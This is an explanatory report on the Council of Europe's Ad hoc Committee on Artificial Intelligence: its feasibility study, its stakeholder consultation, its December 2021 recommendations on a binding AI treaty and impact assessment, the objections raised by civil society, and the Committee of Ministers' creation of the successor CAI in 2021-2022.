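# The CAHAI's final report to the Committee of Ministers and the creation of the Council of Europe's Committee on Artificial Intelligence

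## The Council of Europe and its first AI committee, 2019-2021

The Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) was a group of government experts that worked from 2019 to 2021 for the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation in Strasbourg. Its task was to examine whether an international legal framework for artificial intelligence was feasible and what it could contain. The committee adopted a feasibility study in December 2020 and a paper on the possible elements of a framework a year later. Its successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), negotiated the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, a treaty that the Council of Europe adopted in May 2024.

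### The organisation and its treaties

The Council of Europe was founded in 1949. It had 47 member states while the CAHAI sat, and has had 46 since Russia's exit in March 2022. It is separate from the European Union, which has two bodies with similar names, the European Council and the Council of the European Union. All 27 EU states are also members of the Council of Europe.

The Council of Europe works through treaties between states, above all the European Convention on Human Rights, and through non-binding recommendations. Unlike the Council of Europe, the EU can pass laws that apply directly in its member states, and in April 2021 the European Commission proposed one for AI, the AI Act. Claudia Luciani, a director at the Council of Europe, told a CAHAI working group in June 2021 that the EU's proposal rested on the internal market and the protection of personal data. She argued that the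 Council of Europe could add value on human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, *Abridged Report* of the meeting, 2021).

The Committee of Ministers, which consists of the member states' foreign ministers, is the Council of Europe's decision-making body. The ministers normally meet once a year. Between sessions, their representatives in Strasbourg, the Ministers' Deputies, take most of the decisions, which have the same legal effect as the ministers' own.

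A Council of Europe treaty usually starts with the Committee of Ministers asking a group of experts whether a new text is needed and what it might cover. If the ministers or their Deputies decide to proceed, they give a committee a mandate to negotiate, and government delegations bargain over the wording. The Committee of Ministers then adopts the finished treaty and opens it for signature. A state signs to show that it intends to join, but it takes on the treaty's obligations only when it ratifies, often after a vote in its parliament. The treaty enters into force once enough states have ratified it.

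Ratification, the last step, is the weak one. In the Council of Europe's *Feasibility Study* (2020), the CAHAI pointed out that a government can vote for a convention and sign it but never ratify it, and that no one can force it to ratify sooner. A treaty therefore binds only the states that choose to be bound. Non-member states, including those outside Europe, can usually join if the Committee of Ministers invites them and all the existing parties agree. By late 2020, the organisation's data protection treaty, Convention 108, had 55 parties and its Budapest Convention on Cybercrime had 64, both more than the organisation's number of members.

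### The CAHAI's mandate, members and working groups

The Deputies set up the CAHAI on 11 September 2019, at their 1353rd meeting. The European Commission's *Recommendation for a Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022) describes the committee's task as examining the "feasibility and potential elements" of legal rules for designing, developing and using AI. This mandate gave the committee no authority to negotiate, and the committee could have fulfilled it by concluding that no AI treaty was needed.

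Each of the 47 governments appointed a representative with expertise in digital governance and the legal side of AI. According to the Council of Europe's *CAHAI* page, they sat alongside representatives of six observer states: Canada, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico and the United States. The EU, the UN (UNESCO in particular), the OECD and the OSCE also sent representatives, as did technology companies, business associations, universities and civil society groups. Observers could attend and speak but not vote. The chair was Gregor Strojin, an adviser to the president of Slovenia's Supreme Court, and the vice-chair was Peggy Valcke, a law professor at KU Leuven in Belgium.

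Three working groups did most of the work between plenary meetings:

- The Policy Development Group first met in September 2020 and worked on the Feasibility Study. In 2021 it moved on to a method for assessing an AI system's impact on human rights, and to guidance for public bodies that use AI.
- The Consultations and Outreach Group ran the public consultation. A Council of Europe paper on its tasks gives its make-up as 13 representatives of member states and 10 participants and observers.
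- The Legal Frameworks Group first met in February 2021, after the plenary had adopted the study, and prepared the legal elements. It split into seven sub-groups, each with its own topic.

Participants without a vote could still influence the committee's work. Homo Digitalis (2020), a Greek digital rights organisation, reported that its co-founder Eleftherios Chelioudakis had spent four months helping to write the Feasibility Study as a member of the policy group. The legal group also did more than the word "examining" suggests. By June 2021 it had a document entitled "Preliminary draft Model Provisions", which the Council of Europe report of that month describes as a mock-up of a possible future legal instrument. The committee was therefore already trying out treaty language, though it had no mandate to agree on any.

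### The Feasibility Study of December 2020

The plenary adopted the study on 17 December 2020, at the end of a three-day online meeting. The study started from the premise that existing law already applied to AI, since human rights treaties apply whatever the technology. But states had written most of those treaties before AI systems were in wide use, and the European Court of Human Rights had not yet decided a case specifically about AI.

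The CAHAI's main complaint about existing law was that its rights are too general to settle AI disputes predictably. For example, judges might disagree about whether the right to a fair trial includes a right to inspect and challenge evidence that an AI system produced. The committee suggested spelling out what such rights include. Lawmakers could likewise turn the right to non-discrimination into a duty on developers to look for and reduce unjust bias throughout a system's life.

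The committee named human oversight, technical robustness, transparency and explainability as safeguards with no explicit legal basis or only a partial one. Convention 108+, the modernised data protection treaty, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision made solely by a machine, but it covers only personal data. The right also may not apply if an official simply clicks "approve" on whatever the software recommends, because the machine may then not have made the decision "solely" by itself. Discrimination law has a similar gap because it typically protects listed characteristics such as gender or ethnicity, while an AI system can sort people into new groups that match none of them and charge one group higher prices.

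The committee found two further gaps that affected society as a whole. People can go to court when an AI system violates their rights, but the equivalent remedies were underdeveloped for damage to elections or the legal system. The lack of common rules across borders also left companies uncertain and small countries heavily dependent on their neighbours' decisions.

The committee thought voluntary ethics codes did not fill these gaps. Two consultants, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, had reviewed 116 such documents for it. The documents shared broad principles but differed sharply on practice. Transparency was the most common principle, but it was unclear whether it meant publishing source code, opening up training data or something else. Thirty member states had an AI strategy or policy, but only four reported laws on specific AI systems, such as rules for testing self-driving cars.

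The committee then compared ways of closing the gaps.

**Amending existing treaties.** A protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights would make the strongest statement, and people would not have to wait for the right case to reach the Court. But it would suit broad rights better than detailed duties, and it would bring technical disputes to an already overburdened court. Existing national data protection authorities could enforce an updated Convention 108+, but the convention's scope is too narrow, and states had finished revising it only in 2018. Amending both treaties would cover more issues but take a long time.

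A new treaty could be an ordinary convention or a framework convention. Both are binding and have the same legal status. An ordinary convention typically creates specific rights and obligations, while a framework convention sets out principles and gives each state wide choice in how to carry them out. Individuals therefore usually cannot rely on a framework convention until their own parliament has legislated. The committee worried that a detailed convention might be premature, because states might refuse to join or the rules might hold back useful research. A framework convention lowers that risk, and states can add stricter protocols later. The Parliamentary Assembly, the organisation's body of national parliamentarians, had already called for a binding instrument, possibly a convention, in October 2020.

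Non-binding texts such as recommendations, guides and certification schemes are quick to write and easy to revise, but they lack effective enforcement. The committee concluded that they could not be enough on their own where AI affects human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The CAHAI proposed combining a binding "horizontal" instrument, which would lay down common principles for AI in all sectors, with further texts, binding or not, for particular sectors. It did not choose between a convention and a framework convention.

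The study left an important choice open, because its two halves support different answers. If existing rights fall short because they are too general, a treaty of general principles is an odd remedy, and much would depend on what states did with it at home. The argument for a framework convention is mainly political. More states are likely to ratify it, and a more precise treaty would protect few people if few states ratified it.

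The committee was cautious about outright bans. It proposed that regulation should depend on risk, with no extra rules for harmless uses. Where a use posed "significant" or unknown risks that existing law could not adequately reduce, states should consider further restrictions and, if essential, a ban or moratorium. *The Council of Europe’s Feasibility Study on AI*, a summary on the website AI-Regulation, lists the committee's examples of possible "red lines": remote biometric recognition, tracking that could lead to mass surveillance or social scoring (rating people on their behaviour), and covert manipulation of individuals. The committee offered these examples for discussion and did not ask states to prohibit them.

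### The public consultation of spring 2021

After finishing the study, the CAHAI asked outsiders what the framework should contain. The consultation ran from 30 March to 9 May 2021 and was open to institutions but not to private individuals. The CAHAI's secretariat wrote up the results with Marc-Antoine Dilhac, an outside academic expert, in the Council of Europe's *Draft analysis of the Multi-Stakeholder Consultation* (2021), dated 17 June. The outreach group reviewed the draft on 22 and 23 June, and the final version is dated 23 June. The figures below come from the draft.

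The committee received 260 replies. Civil society sent 31% of them, government and public administration 28%, academia 20%, business 19% and the internet technical community under 2%. Most replies (234) came from Europe, with 17 from North America, seven from Asia and one each from Africa and South America. The respondents were organisations that chose to take part, so their replies are not a representative sample of European opinion.

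Three questions asked how the law should treat AI systems at different levels of risk to human rights, democracy and the rule of law:

| Preferred treatment | High risk, high probability | Low risk, high probability | High risk, low probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 28.8% | 4.2% | 6.9% |
| Moratorium | 10.8% | 4.6% | 13.5% |
| Binding law | 51.9% | 57.7% | 61.2% |
| Self-regulation | 5.4% | 28.5% | 13.5% |

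A majority of respondents favoured binding law in every column. Self-regulation had sizeable minority support only where the harm would be small, and 85% of respondents disagreed that self-regulation by companies is sufficient.

Support for bans depended heavily on the question. For systems "proven to violate human rights" or to undermine democracy or the rule of law, 55% wanted a ban and 6% opposed one. Another 34% answered "other", mostly without explanation. One government suggested pressing developers to fix a faulty system first, and reserving immediate bans for systems whose purpose conflicts with human rights. On social scoring, 78% agreed that public institutions should not use AI to promote or discredit a way of life or opinion.

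Among respondents, 53% supported a ban on facial recognition in public spaces, 25% opposed it and 22% were undecided. Some of the disagreement was visible in the written comments, where civil society groups used the word "surveillance" almost two hundred times, public bodies just under twenty times and companies barely ten.

The secretariat concluded that 74% of stakeholders supported a legally binding instrument, and this became the consultation's best-known figure. In the detailed results, however, 74% is the share who disagreed that existing legal instruments, binding and non-binding together, are sufficient. Someone could hold that view and still prefer better guidelines to a treaty. The table is better evidence. Its three compulsory options add up to between 67% and 92%, depending on the level of risk, so the secretariat was probably right that most respondents wanted binding rules.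 But "binding law" could equally mean national legislation or the EU's AI Act, which the Commission proposed while the consultation was open, so the case for a Council of Europe treaty in particular was weaker than the 74% figure implied.

The format also drew criticism from Global Partners Digital (2021), a digital rights organisation, which objected that many of the most important questions only let people rank options or agree or disagree with broad statements. The secretariat acknowledged similar complaints and replied that a short list of options forces respondents to set priorities. *AI policy, message delivered*, from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), nevertheless presented the results as clear support for a binding instrument.

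Andrey Neznamov, the outreach group's Russian co-chair, reminded colleagues in June that the analysis of the replies bound nobody and that the Committee of Ministers would decide what to do with the CAHAI's output. Strojin told the same meeting that the foreign ministers had already reaffirmed at their session of 21 May, before the analysis was ready, that work was heading towards a binding instrument covering all sectors, "while keeping an open mind". The CAHAI's plenary took note of the results in early July. According to the Council of Europe's *Upcoming CAHAI plenary meeting* page, the plenary told the legal and policy groups to take them into account in the remaining drafting.

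## What the committee recommended in December 2021

The CAHAI held its sixth and last plenary from 30 November to 2 December 2021. Delegations spent most of the three days reviewing and amending the draft Possible Elements paper. According to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Meeting Report and List of Decisions* (2021), they adopted the paper unanimously and told the secretariat to submit it to the Committee of Ministers.

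Russia attached a statement asking that the last two chapters, XII on impact assessments and XIII on AI in the public sector, be read in line with the earlier ones. It also saw no evident need for a separate instrument on the public sector, since the binding treaty would cover it. Russia had a point about the overlap, because some ideas appear both in the chapters on the binding treaty, which the legal group wrote, and in the last two, which the policy group wrote. One example is the right to deal with a person instead of a machine (paragraphs 40 and 61).

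The Council of Europe's *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2022), the text that went to the Deputies, has 62 numbered paragraphs on ten pages. Its main recommendation, in paragraph 4, is that the framework "should take the form of a legally binding transversal instrument", meaning a treaty that covers AI in all sectors. Further texts could follow for particular sectors, as in the Feasibility Study.

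The committee again did not choose between an ordinary convention and a framework convention, though it leaned slightly towards the former. In paragraph 17 it said it would "tend to favour" combining obligations on states with direct rights for individuals, which framework conventions usually lack, so that states would apply the treaty more uniformly.

All of these recommendations were advice to future negotiators, so even those worded with "should" were not binding. On some subjects, the committee used weaker wording, saying only that negotiators "could" include something or ought to "consider" it. These were mostly the subjects on which governments had the most to lose.

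### The binding treaty (paragraphs 11-44)

The committee wanted the treaty to cover the development, design and application of AI by public authorities and private companies. It listed terms that the treaty should define, including "artificial intelligence system" and "unlawful harm", but offered no definitions. It also warned against restating human rights law. Under paragraph 15, negotiators should adapt existing rights only where careful examination showed that those rights did not protect people well enough against AI.

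In paragraph 6, the committee excluded national defence from the scope because Article 1(d) of the Council of Europe's Statute, its founding treaty, places defence outside the organisation's remit. It did not decide whether to include national security or "dual use" systems, which can serve both civilian and military purposes, but said these questions "should be further considered", taking into account "possible difficulties". Delegations had already argued about dual use at the fifth plenary in July 2021, where some wanted to leave it out of the elements on scope completely, according to the Council of Europe's meeting report.

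In paragraph 7, the committee recommended drafting the treaty so that states outside Europe could join. It argued that AI companies and researchers work across borders, so a wider membership would put them under similar rules. It cited the Budapest Convention as a precedent.

In paragraphs 18 to 21, the committee recommended that the treaty provide for a method of classifying AI systems by risk, for example as "low risk", "high risk" or "unacceptable risk". Basic rules such as transparency would apply to every system, because without them nobody could work out which class a system belonged in. Heavier duties would apply only to riskier systems.

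For the top class, the treaty should "provide for the possibility" of a full or partial ban or moratorium. The committee attached strict conditions:

- Someone must have identified an unacceptable risk on an objective basis.
- No other feasible and equally efficient measure can reduce that risk.
- A review procedure must allow the state to lift the ban if the risk falls far enough.

The committee said that two kinds of system "may require particular attention": those that use biometrics to identify or categorise people or infer their emotions, especially where this leads to mass surveillance, and those that use social scoring to decide who gets essential services. It allowed for "possible legitimate exceptions" for both, so it did not propose to ban anything outright. Most respondents to the spring consultation had wanted to ban systems proven to violate human rights, but under the committee's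 conditions such a system would not be banned if its operator could feasibly fix it.

The committee's wording is firmest on public authorities. In paragraph 34, it recommended a "mandatory right to human review of decisions taken or informed by an AI system", along with an effective remedy and meaningful information about the system's role. The words "or informed" extend the right to decisions in which an official approved the software's recommendation, which closes the gap that the Feasibility Study had found in Convention 108+. However, the right to review does not apply where there are "competing legitimate overriding grounds", and the committee did not say what these might be.

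Paragraphs 39 and 40 extend protection to decisions made with AI in the private sector, such as a bank's decisions on loans. People affected by such decisions should have a remedy before a national authority and a right to know that AI played a part. They should also know when they are dealing with a machine and be able to choose contact with a human. Any exception should have a basis in law and be "necessary and proportionate in a democratic society". This is the usual human rights test and is stricter than the exception in paragraph 34.

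On enforcement and several other matters, the strength of the recommendation varies a good deal:

| Subject | Paragraph | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of whistle-blowers | 41 | "should also include" |
| Duty on states to ensure compliance | 43 | "should include" |
| Committee of the parties to support implementation | 44 | "should also contain" |
| Independent national supervisory authorities | 43 | "should be considered for inclusion" |
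| Bans on research and development | 21 | "should also be considered" |
| AI's influence on public opinion | 36 | "should therefore be considered" |
| Common approach to civil liability | 42 | "useful to examine" |

In paragraph 43, the committee recommended that states be required to ensure compliance, but it presented an independent authority with its own powers and staff only as something to consider. A government could therefore follow the firm recommendation and leave enforcement to the ministries that use the systems. The committee expected existing national law to cover most cases of civil liability, which determines who pays for damage.

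### The HUDERIA and the public sector (paragraphs 45-62)

Part III starts with the HUDERIA, a procedure for finding out how an AI system might harm human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Every AI system would go through a short initial review. Only systems with "clear and objective indications of relevant risks" would then need the full assessment, which has four main steps:

1. Identify the relevant risks.
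2. Assess how likely and how severe the effects are. Paragraph 51 lists factors to look at, including the system's autonomy, the quality of its data, its scale, and whether the harm is reversible.
3. Work out who is responsible for preventing the harm, and what part the people affected play in this.
4. Choose measures to reduce the harm, and keep evaluating the system.

The organisation would repeat the assessment after any substantial change to the system, and would involve more outsiders the more serious the possible impact.

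The committee acknowledged that harm to democracy or the rule of law can be harder to assess than harm to individual rights, so it used rights as a proxy. To assess harm to democracy, for example, an assessor can ask whether a system hampers free elections or freedom of assembly.

The Council of Europe's working draft *Human Rights, Democracy and Rule of Law Impact Assessment of AI systems* (2021) explains that the HUDERIA only identifies risks and does not weigh them against benefits, so a large saving of public money cannot remove a risk from the assessment. The decision whether the benefits justify using the system comes later, and any restriction of a right must still be proportionate and necessary.

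The committee proposed the HUDERIA as a non-binding model. It gave no single reason for this, but its remarks suggest concerns about cost and compatibility with national rules. Full assessments take time and resources, and in paragraph 47 the committee described requiring assessments that diverge from a country's existing regulatory approach as "unjustifiably costly and burdensome". It treated impact assessment as part of the overall framework, but said the HUDERIA model itself "need not necessarily" be in the treaty. A state might therefore have to make sure that someone assesses risky systems, but be free to choose the method.

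The policy group had identified a drawback to that freedom in its own draft. Companies already used many different methods for data protection impact assessments, so the results were hard to compare. A voluntary model could easily lead to the same problem.

The policy group had asked the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, to make its four steps usable. *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021) sets out the result, which the institute submitted in September 2021. The framework starts with a questionnaire that automatically produces a report on the risks identified and the actions the project team should take. The team then consults the people affected and carries out the HUDERIA with them. Finally, the team builds an "assurance case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that it has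 met its goals.

The Turing proposal runs to more than 320 pages, about 130 of which are the template for the opening questionnaire. The CAHAI's nine paragraphs keep the proposal's outline but omit its forms. This was probably sensible for a paper addressed to foreign ministries, but it left open the hardest practical question of how a small public body would find the staff to do all this. The Council of Europe's *Outline of HUDERIA Risk and Impact Assessment Methodology* (2022) shows that the CAI's secretariat took up the work the following May.

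The remaining paragraphs, 54 to 62, cover a public authority's AI system from design through procurement and development to use. The authority would first ask whether AI suits the problem. It would involve staff and affected people early, keep records during development and, where appropriate, have an independent auditor check the system and publish the results. Public registers would list each system's purpose, makers, performance and HUDERIA result. Paragraph 62 also recommends training for officials and the public.

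The committee said that a binding or non-binding instrument "could" address most of these points, but it did not ask for one. Paragraph 33 also keeps the details of social benefits, education and health care out of the main treaty. If states agreed with Russia that a further public sector instrument was unnecessary, many of the paper's most practical suggestions would not be included in any instrument.

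### An illustration: scoring benefit claims for fraud

The following case is invented, and the committee did not discuss it. A city welfare office buys software that gives every claimant a fraud score from 0 to 100. Staff investigate anyone who scores above 80 and suspend that person's payments during the investigation.

The initial review would almost certainly lead to a full HUDERIA, since the system affects the income of many people with few other resources. In the first step, the office would identify the rights at risk, such as privacy, non-discrimination and a fair hearing. The right to a fair hearing also serves as a proxy for the rule of law.

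In the second step it might find that the software learned from past investigations concentrated in a few poor districts. The software would then give people there high scores partly because inspectors used to look there. The office can pay back money it wrongly withheld, but that would not undo an eviction.

The third step would establish whether the vendor, the office or the individual caseworker is responsible for mistakes. Public sector rules would apply to the vendor too, because the committee wanted them to cover private companies acting for public bodies (paragraphs 35 and 56). In the fourth step, the office might retrain the software on a random sample of claims and suspend payments only after a caseworker has found evidence. It would then check regularly whether the error rates had fallen.

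The system would probably be classed as high risk. It is a little like the social scoring in paragraph 21, because a number affects access to an essential service. But there are feasible ways to reduce the risk, so the system does not meet the conditions for a ban.

If the office still suspends a claimant's payments by mistake, under paragraph 34 she should learn that a score played a part in the decision. She could also ask for a human to review it, even though a caseworker signed it. If that failed, she could go to a court or another national authority.

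The office might reply that explaining its scores would help fraudsters avoid detection. Under paragraph 34, this could limit both the explanation and the review if it counts as an "overriding" ground. Under paragraph 40, the office would need a legal basis and would have to show that the secrecy was necessary and proportionate. Both paragraphs apply to the case, and the committee did not say which test prevails.

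### The objections from civil society

The day after the plenary, four organisations criticised the outcome in ECNL's *Joint Statement on the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They were AlgorithmWatch, Global Partners Digital, Homo Digitalis and the Conference of International NGOs of the Council of Europe (CINGO), which ECNL represented on the committee. The four praised the Council of Europe for letting them take part in the CAHAI's work, but wrote that the recommendations "fall far short of what is needed". They particularly regretted that many member states clearly intended to narrow the treaty's scope and weaken its safeguards.

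The paper was not yet public, and the statement cites no passage from it. The complaint about safeguards seems to me about half right. The committee recommended a remedy, human review and a right to information, and it wanted private companies covered. But the open-ended exception in paragraph 34 could leave the right to review with little effect, and the committee only asked negotiators to consider independent supervision. It is harder to judge whether member states had weakened earlier drafts, because the plenary decided not to release the working groups' unpublished material.

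ECNL's more specific objection concerned security. *The Council of Europe's recommendation for a legal framework on AI*, an article on the AI-Regulation website, reported that ECNL criticised the exclusion of national security and military uses. Francesca Fanucci of ECNL told Politico it was "particularly worrisome" that member states could decide whether to include dual-use AI. Her description fits paragraph 6 better than the word "exclusion" does, because the committee excluded only national defence and left national security and dual-use AI to the governments that would negotiate.

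The committee had little scope to make recommendations on defence because Article 1(d) of the organisation's founding Statute (Council of Europe, 1949) excludes "matters relating to national defence" from its remit. Even a recommendation to amend that article needs a unanimous vote in the Committee of Ministers. According to *Council of Europe at 72* (Forde, 2021), the founders excluded defence because they wanted to divide the work among the new post-war organisations, leave military matters to the new alliances and reassure neutral states.

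The lawyer Douwe Korff argued in *Opinion on the implications of the exclusion from new binding European instruments* (2022) that the European Convention on Human Rights and other Council of Europe treaties apply to military activities, so the Statute's clause does not require an AI treaty to exempt them. Forde likewise considers the clause's legitimate scope "exceptionally narrow", but adds that weaponry, defence spending and alliances have remained largely taboo. I think the Statute gives good grounds for leaving out autonomous weapons, but much weaker grounds for leaving out, say, an army's use of AI to screen job applicants. The committee did not make this distinction.

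The Statute does not mention national security, so it gave the committee no reason to leave that question open. The European Convention lets a state restrict certain rights on grounds of national security, provided that the restriction has a basis in law and is necessary and proportionate. In CINGO's *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* (2023), the NGOs asked for the AI treaty either to do the same or not to mention national security. They pointed out that countries such as the United States and Japan might join the treaty without being bound by the European Convention. An exemption would therefore matter most for the non-European members that the CAHAI, in paragraph 7, hoped to attract. The committee probably left the question open because it needed a text that all its members could accept.

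The critics' case is strongest on dual use. AlgorithmWatch's *Joint Civil Society Statement ahead of the Inaugural Meeting of the Committee* (2022), signed by five organisations, argued that a very wide range of AI systems could in principle serve a military purpose. An image-recognition model that sorts parcels might also help to identify targets. Excluding every system with a possible military use would exempt many ordinary ones, so the signatories asked for the treaty to cover all civilian uses, even of systems that could also be used militarily. Article 1(d) does not prevent this. The signatories also said they would oppose any treaty that left out national security. According to the European Commission (2025), the final text largely leaves it out, on the understanding that states still respect international human rights law.

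## How the Ministers created a successor and ordered a treaty, 2021-2022

The Committee of Ministers began planning the next step before the CAHAI's paper reached the Ministers' Deputies in December 2021. In May the foreign ministers had set a target date for opening negotiations, and in November their Deputies had created the committee that would conduct them.

### The Hamburg session, 21 May 2021

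The Council of Europe's *Need for democratic governance of artificial intelligence* (2021) reproduces the decisions on AI that the ministers made at their 131st session, held by video conference from Hamburg. The ministers took note of the Feasibility Study and gave priority to work on "an appropriate legal framework" based on the organisation's human rights standards and "conducive to innovation". They also asked their Deputies to focus on a possible framework that "can be composed of" a binding instrument for all sectors and further binding or non-binding texts for particular sectors. Negotiations on the main instrument were to start by the next ministerial session, in May 2022.

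The CAHAI had proposed the same two layers in the Feasibility Study five months earlier, so the study probably shaped the decision. But the ministers committed themselves to less than the study recommended. They set a date for negotiating a treaty without deciding that they wanted one. They described the framework as only "possible" and wrote that it "can" include a binding instrument, and the Deputies still had to examine "the full range of possible options". Strojin told his colleagues that June that work was heading towards a binding instrument, which was right about the direction but a little firmer than the text.

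On 7 July 2021, the Deputies replied to the Parliamentary Assembly's call for a binding instrument. They quoted the Hamburg decision at length but added no commitment of their own.

In Hamburg the ministers also introduced four-year programmes but kept two-year budgets, as the Council of Europe reported in its 2021 review. The first programme would start in January 2022, and the Deputies had to settle the committees' mandates before then.

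### The CAI's terms of reference, November 2021

The Deputies did this at their budget meeting of 23-25 November 2021. The Council of Europe's *Programme and Budget 2022-2025* (2021) contains the terms of reference of about 40 committees, on subjects from counter-terrorism to cosmetics. The CAI's take up two pages.

The CAHAI opened its last plenary five days after the budget meeting ended, so the Deputies approved the new committee's mandate before the CAHAI had adopted its advice. The most likely explanation is the budget calendar. The CAHAI's work was due to end at the end of the year, and if the Deputies had waited to examine the advice, the Council of Europe would have had no AI committee for some months. They probably also knew roughly what the advice would contain, since their own governments' experts were drafting it.

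The Deputies told the CAI to "establish an international negotiation process" and to draft a legal framework for AI. This was the main change from the CAHAI's mandate. The Deputies repeated the Hamburg wording that the framework "can be composed of" a binding instrument for all sectors. They left out "possible" and the reference to the full range of options. The CAI therefore had to produce a framework, but not necessarily one that included a treaty.

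The CAI's only listed deliverable was an "appropriate legal instrument", due by 15 November 2023. This wording was vague enough that the CAI could have met its terms by drafting a recommendation to governments. The Deputies were more precise with some other committees. In the same document, they required the organisation's human rights steering committee to produce a "Draft Recommendation" on the environment and a "Draft non-binding legal instrument" on crises.

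The Deputies also gave other committees smaller AI tasks, planning some of the additional texts while the form of the main one was still open. The gender equality and anti-discrimination committees were to study AI and discrimination by the end of 2023 and, depending on the results, might draft a specific instrument by the end of 2025. The human rights committee was to write a handbook on human rights and AI by the end of 2024.

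**Innovation.** The CAI's terms use the phrase "conducive to innovation" twice, once in the task and once in the deliverable, but don't define it. A government could take it as a request for practical help to developers or as a reason to oppose strict duties on them. The CAHAI's paper, adopted a week later, contained two fairly modest ideas for applying it. Paragraph 23 recommended a general rule that research and development should be free, subject to certain limits and to human rights standards. Paragraph 24 would encourage states to set up "regulatory sandboxes", in which developers test AI systems under a regulator's supervision.

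The Deputies invited each member state's government to send the committee one or more representatives "of the highest possible rank" in digital governance and the law of AI. Each state had one vote, however many people it sent. The Council of Europe paid travel costs for one representative per state, or two for the chair's state.

The international organisations and the six non-member states that had attended the CAHAI's meetings could again take part without a vote. The states outside Europe that the CAHAI hoped would join the treaty could therefore argue over its wording, and they had some leverage because they could decline to join if they disliked the result.

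Companies and civil society groups that had been observers to the CAHAI kept that status at the CAI, including AlgorithmWatch, Global Partners Digital and Homo Digitalis. CINGO could attend as a body of the Council of Europe. All four critics of the CAHAI's December outcome could therefore attend the CAI's meetings from the start.

The Deputies planned three plenary meetings in 2022 and four in 2023, each lasting three days. That gave the CAI 21 days of plenary time before its deadline. A nine-member bureau, which prepares the committee's work, would meet as often as the plenary, for one day each time.

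The CAI's budget for plenaries, bureau meetings and working groups, including travel, interpretation and translation, was €173,800 for 2022 and €225,100 for 2023. Its secretariat had one and a half posts, while the human rights steering committee had five and a half, though that committee also had 21 deliverables. This was little for negotiating a treaty among 47 governments, so the CAI depended on delegations and the chair to draft text between meetings.

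The mandate ran from 1 January 2022 to 31 December 2024, with the last year provisional until the Deputies adopted the next budget. According to the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* web page, the committee sat until 2025, and more observer states joined it during its work.

### The paper before the Deputies, December 2021 to February 2022

The Council of Europe issued the Possible Elements paper to the Deputies on 17 December 2021 as CM(2021)173-add, restricted until they had examined it. The cover page lists it for a meeting of the GR-J, the Deputies' rapporteur group for legal questions, on 3 February 2022 and for the Deputies' own 1425th meeting on 16 February. An outside paper, *The Council of Europe's recommendation for a legal framework on AI*, also said that the Committee of Ministers would discuss the Possible Elements paper in February, and added that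 negotiations would start in May and ratification might follow by 2024.

It is unclear what the Deputies decided on 16 February. The European Commission's account goes from the CAHAI's paper to the CAI's terms of reference and then to the CAI's first plenary, without mentioning the February meeting. The list of decisions from that plenary doesn't mention a February decision either. The Deputies may have only taken note of the paper, as they had done with the Feasibility Study in 2021, or they may have passed it to the CAI with an instruction to use it. Two later statements make the second possibility plausible.

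The first is the Council of Europe's *Artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2022), a reply to the Parliamentary Assembly that the Deputies adopted on 20 April 2022. In it, the Committee of Ministers wrote that the CAI was to develop an instrument "based on" the CAHAI's Possible Elements paper. The second is from the Commission, which wrote in August 2022 that the CAI's terms of reference required it to take account of the paper.

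The terms contain no such requirement. Neither the November 2021 version nor the updated extract, the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2021), mentions the paper. The CAHAI had not yet adopted it when the Deputies approved the terms. The closest provision is an instruction to follow up the Hamburg decisions, in which the ministers had taken note of the CAHAI's work in general.

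A February decision instructing the CAI to use the paper would explain both statements. A drafting error could also explain them. The terms call for an instrument "based on the Council of Europe's standards", and the paper's full title contains the same words. Whoever drafted the April reply may have written the title instead of referring to the standards, and the Commission may have relied on the reply. In either case, the Commission was wrong about the terms themselves, but it was probably right that the Ministers expected the CAI to work from the paper.

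The April reply also gives some idea of what the Ministers meant by innovation. They warned against letting "disproportionately strict regulations" put people and companies in member states at a disadvantage against competitors elsewhere. This concern about how strict the rules are goes further than the CAHAI's sandboxes.

### Russia's exit and the Rome plenary, March-April 2022

On 16 March 2022, Russia ceased to be a member of the Council of Europe because of its war against Ukraine. It had been due to pay almost €34 million of the organisation's €477 million budget for 2022, according to Agence Europe's *Committee of Ministers of Foreign Affairs in Turin saves Council of* (2022). Russia's departure had little direct effect on the CAI. In the updated extract of the CAI's terms, the Council of Europe cut the number of representatives whose travel it would pay for in 2023 from 48 to 47, and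 reduced that year's plenary budget by €2,700.

The political effect of Russia's exit is harder to judge. Russia had supplied a co-chair of the CAHAI's outreach group, and its statement on the Possible Elements paper assumed there would be a binding treaty. Its exit therefore probably did not decide whether there would be one.

The CAI held its first plenary in Rome from 4 to 6 April. In *Opening of the First Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, Bjørn Berge, the Council of Europe's Deputy Secretary General, told delegates that their work "could result in a legally binding convention". The Ministers had not yet decided what form the result would take.

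The Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2022) lists the participants' names and posts. Their ranks varied more than the phrase "highest possible rank" implies. Armenia and Bulgaria sent deputy ministers, Belgium and Spain sent law professors, and Albania sent a police commissioner. Many delegates came from ministries of justice or foreign affairs, and others came from digital agencies. Cyprus and Iceland did not send any delegates.

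The committee elected Thomas Schneider, an ambassador and vice-director of the Swiss Federal Office of Communications, as chair for one year, with the option of a second. Strojin, who had chaired the CAHAI, became vice-chair. Valcke, his deputy there, joined the bureau, as did members from Estonia, Finland, France, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom.

Strojin then presented the Possible Elements paper. The committee took note of his presentation and discussed it with him, but did not endorse the paper or formally adopt it as the basis for negotiations. Instead, delegates discussed an outline that the CAI's secretariat had prepared.

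After that discussion, the committee unanimously recommended to the Committee of Ministers that the "appropriate legal instrument" be legally binding and open to interested non-member states. It said this would give the Council of Europe the "most efficient and comprehensive legal framework". The recommendation did not specify whether the instrument should be an ordinary convention or a framework convention, or what it should contain.

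The CAI's terms allowed a treaty but also required it to act in line with the Ministers' decisions. If it had started on a text without asking, months of negotiation would have been wasted if the Ministers had then chosen a recommendation. The delegates' unanimity also made a refusal unlikely, because they represented the same governments as the foreign ministers, and any minister who opposed a treaty would have had to overrule a colleague's official who had just supported one.

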